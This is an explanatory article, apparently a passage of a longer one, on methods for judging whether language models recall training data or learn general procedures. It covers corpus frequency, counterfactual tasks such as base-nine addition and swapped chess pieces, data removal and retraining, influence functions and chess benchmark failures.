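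The team trained models with 400 million to 3.4 billion weights on four public corpora. On each of ten tests, corpora with a lower UCE produced higher accuracy. The team then ranked the documents in the DCLM corpus by how much they helped to match seven tests, and trained models with 1.3 billion weights on the top 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, using 70 billion tokens each time. Average accuracy on the seven tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in UCE, with a correlation of −0.997 between accuracy and UCE. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend.

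So changing the mix of documents improved the targeted tests specifically. This doesn't show that the models had memorised the answers. Every corpus covered nearly all of the tests' vocabulary, and documents with the right words presumably also contain relevant facts and arguments. Kim and colleagues' measure counts single words, so it can't distinguish a page that teaches chess tactics from one that only mentions bishops often.

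A frequency effect shows that practice matters. People also do better with familiar material, even when they aren't just reciting it, so the effect alone doesn't show that a model is only reciting. If an ability shows no frequency effect at all, that is good evidence for a general procedure, provided that the test includes items too rare for the model to recall.

When a model's training corpus is closed, researchers can use a public corpus as a stand-in. This should work reasonably well for trivia, because Kandpal and colleagues found that the order of facts from common to rare was nearly the same in five corpora. It works badly when the developer has added a special collection, which outsiders may not know about. For example, an estimate of how much chess was in GPT-4's training data could have been far off if it was based on ordinary web text.

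### Changing the rules

Outsiders can always change the task, even when they can't see the corpus. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took 11 tasks that models do well and altered one assumption in each. Addition is the simplest example. In ordinary base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. In base nine, which has no digit 9, it is 100:

```
7 + 2 = nine, so write 0 and carry 1
2 + 6 + 1 = nine, so write 0 and carry 1
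result: 100
```

Anyone who understands carrying can add in base nine with a little care. Base nine is a better test than base sixteen because programmers use base sixteen and the web contains many examples of it.

In the chess task, the bishops and knights swap starting squares, and the model must judge whether a series of opening moves is legal. In normal chess, White can begin with `1. Nf3` but not with `1. Ng3`. After the swap, the reverse is true. A model that relies on stored openings would get both wrong, while one that tracks the board and knows how a knight moves should get both right. Another task requires guitar chords for an instrument with altered tuning, so the model has to work out the notes and not just remember the usual finger positions.

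GPT-4 and the other models did consistently worse on the altered tasks, though often still better than chance. They had probably learned something general but also relied on familiarity with the standard version. The study included simple questions to check that a model had understood the new rule, since a wrong answer might otherwise only mean that it had missed the instruction.

Scientific American describes an earlier test of the same kind, by Ellie Pavlick and Roma Patel of Brown University. When they told models that red was now green, the models' judgements of other colours shifted to keep the relations between colours, so the models weren't only repeating colour comparisons from the web.

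A drop in performance on an altered task doesn't prove that the model was relying on recall. The altered task can be harder for anyone, and a chess master would also play worse on the first day with swapped pieces. The model may have learned a real rule that holds only for standard chess, which was all it needed to predict its training text. Success under the new rules is more informative, as long as the new version isn't common on the web. Even then, it supports a claim about that task and is far from showing general intelligence.

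### Removing the content and retraining

Researchers can test whether a model needed certain text by training another model without it. Kandpal and colleagues did this for trivia, but translation is a better example of a surprising ability.

PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model that Google released in 2022, could translate between languages although its developers had not deliberately trained it on translated sentences. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou, Cherry and Foster searched its training text and found over 30 million translation pairs, covering at least 44 languages. These pairs appeared incidentally, for example where a web page repeated a sentence in a second language, so PaLM had been trained on translations without its developers intending it.

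Researchers would normally stop searching once they found a likely explanation, but Briakou and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without this bilingual text. Removing it made translation considerably worse, though the effect shrank as the models grew. The bilingual text was therefore only part of the explanation, since the larger models could evidently learn much of what they needed from separate text in each language and any bilingual text the filter had missed.

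Other teams have removed training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats from the corpora of models with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtering held up much better than attempts to suppress the knowledge after a model had learned it. Suppressed knowledge usually comes back after a little further training, so this was good evidence that the filtered models had never learned most of it. They could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

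In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from training data token by token, which preserves more of the other text than deleting whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model performed like an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. The effect of filtering grew with model size, whereas with translation it shrank. One plausible reason is that a large model can infer how two languages correspond from their general structure, but has no basis for inferring a drug's side effects from text that never discusses medicine.

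Removing content from the training data and retraining the model shows whether an ability depended on that content. It doesn't show whether the model memorized examples or learned a rule, because a model that learns the rules of chess from games would also lack the ability if it were trained without any games. If the ability survives, the filter may have missed some examples. This can easily happen, since one corpus that wasn't built for translation contained 30 million translation pairs. Retraining is also expensive, so teams tend to use small models, which may be too small to learn rare content. The results could be different for a large model.

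### Tracing an answer to documents

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining the model. Suppose that *q* is an answer the model gave and *d* is a document from its corpus. Giving *d* slightly more weight in training would change the loss on *q* by roughly this amount, per unit of extra weight:

```
change in loss on q ≈ − gradient(q) · H⁻¹ · gradient(d)
```

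The gradient for each text, *q* or *d*, lists how the loss on that text would change with a small change to each of the model's weights. If training on *q* and training on *d* would move the weights in a similar direction, training on *d* lowers the loss on *q*. *H* describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. For models with billions of weights, *H* is far too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it.

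Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the method to models with 7 and 35 billion weights in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the models' training text and ranked its documents by their influence on factual answers and on worked answers to simple maths problems. The most influential documents often contained the answer to a factual question but rarely the answer to a maths problem. For maths, they tended to show how to solve that type of problem, for instance with a formula or code. A document that helped with one slope calculation often helped with others.

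This is the most detailed reply to the claim that an ability is mere recall if the corpus contains examples of it. The models did depend on particular documents, but those documents supplied a method. This also suggests why code might help with reasoning, since a program spells out a procedure step by step.

The sample was a very small part of the corpus, so documents containing the answers might have been outside it. A document that influences an answer also needn't be necessary for it, because the model might have learned the same thing from many others. GPT-J's lead in coding is similarly hard to trace, since either GitHub or Stack Exchange could have produced it. This test, like corpus searches and removal, requires access to the model and its training text.

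### Failures need the same care

A model may fail at a task because of how it was prompted, rather than because its corpus lacked the material or it can't reason. GPT-4o, for example, seemed hopeless at chess until Dynomight changed the prompt.

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models in 30 games each against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Only models with special training in reasoning scored above 50%. The others won 0.7% of their games on average, but this doesn't show that they knew nothing about chess. The random player checkmated them in only 2.8% of games. They lost 71.9% because they broke the rules of the test, usually by failing to produce a valid action in three attempts or a move within ten turns of conversation.

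The set-up also withheld the earlier moves in the game, which a model trained on game records would need most. Models could ask for a picture of the board and a list of legal moves, and they had to answer in a notation that chess programs use. In Dynomight's tests, copying out the earlier moves was one of the two best ways to improve GPT-4o's play. Kolasani and colleagues chose this format to see whether a model can find a good move from the board alone, which is a reasonable question, but the format doesn't test everything the model has learned about chess.

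But the interface didn't cause all the failures. GPT-4o made no such errors, yet it drew 90% of its games because it couldn't finish off an opponent that was giving its pieces away. Its games lasted 195 half-moves on average, out of a maximum of 200. GPT-4.1-mini made a serious blunder on 31.3% of its moves, compared with 4.2% for the reasoning model o4-mini at its medium setting. o3, at its low setting, had an estimated rating of 758 against a chess program. Kolasani and colleagues found that results varied widely with the prompt and conversation format, so these figures describe a model in one set-up.

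*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* rates some models below a player that moves at random. A model forfeits the game if it plays an illegal move and then another on its second try, whereas the random player never plays an illegal move. GPT-4's first attempts were legal 86.9% of the time. If each move carried an independent risk, it would play 40 moves without an illegal first attempt in about one game in 280. A model may therefore get a low rating because it sometimes fails to track the board, even if its other moves are better than random.

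Post-training can hide an ability, as the chat format did for GPT-4o, or teach one that the model didn't learn from the corpus. The amount of help a model needs can suggest which happened. If a model plays chess badly but three examples in the prompt make it play decently, it must already have known how. If it improves only after long training on new games, the training probably taught it. *ChessArena* trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on chess and brought its play close to that of much larger reasoning models. That shows the model could learn the game, but not whether it had known more than its first results suggested.

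The following table sets out what each result supports, for successes and failures alike:

| Result | Conclusion it supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The output occurs word for word in the corpus | Recall is possible | Whether the model used that text |
| The output doesn't occur in an open corpus | The model didn't copy the whole passage | Whether the corpus holds it in another form |
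| Success rises with frequency | Practice on similar text matters | Recall or a rule, and whether rare items are harder |
| Success holds for very rare items | The model has a procedure that works beyond common cases | How far the procedure extends |
| Success survives a change of rules | The model can adapt its method to new conditions | Whether it can do so in other tasks |
| Success drops under changed rules that the model understood | Part of the ability depends on the familiar version | Stored examples or a narrow rule |
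| The ability disappears when a team removes the content and retrains | The model needed that content | Recall or a rule |
| The ability survives removal | Other text can teach it | Whether the filter missed some examples |
| The most influential documents explain a method | The model learned a procedure from them | Documents outside the sample |
| A better prompt turns failure into success | The model had the ability already | Whether post-training or the first prompt hid it |
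| Failure continues after varied prompts and some further training | The model probably lacked the ability | Missing content, lost formatting or too small a model |
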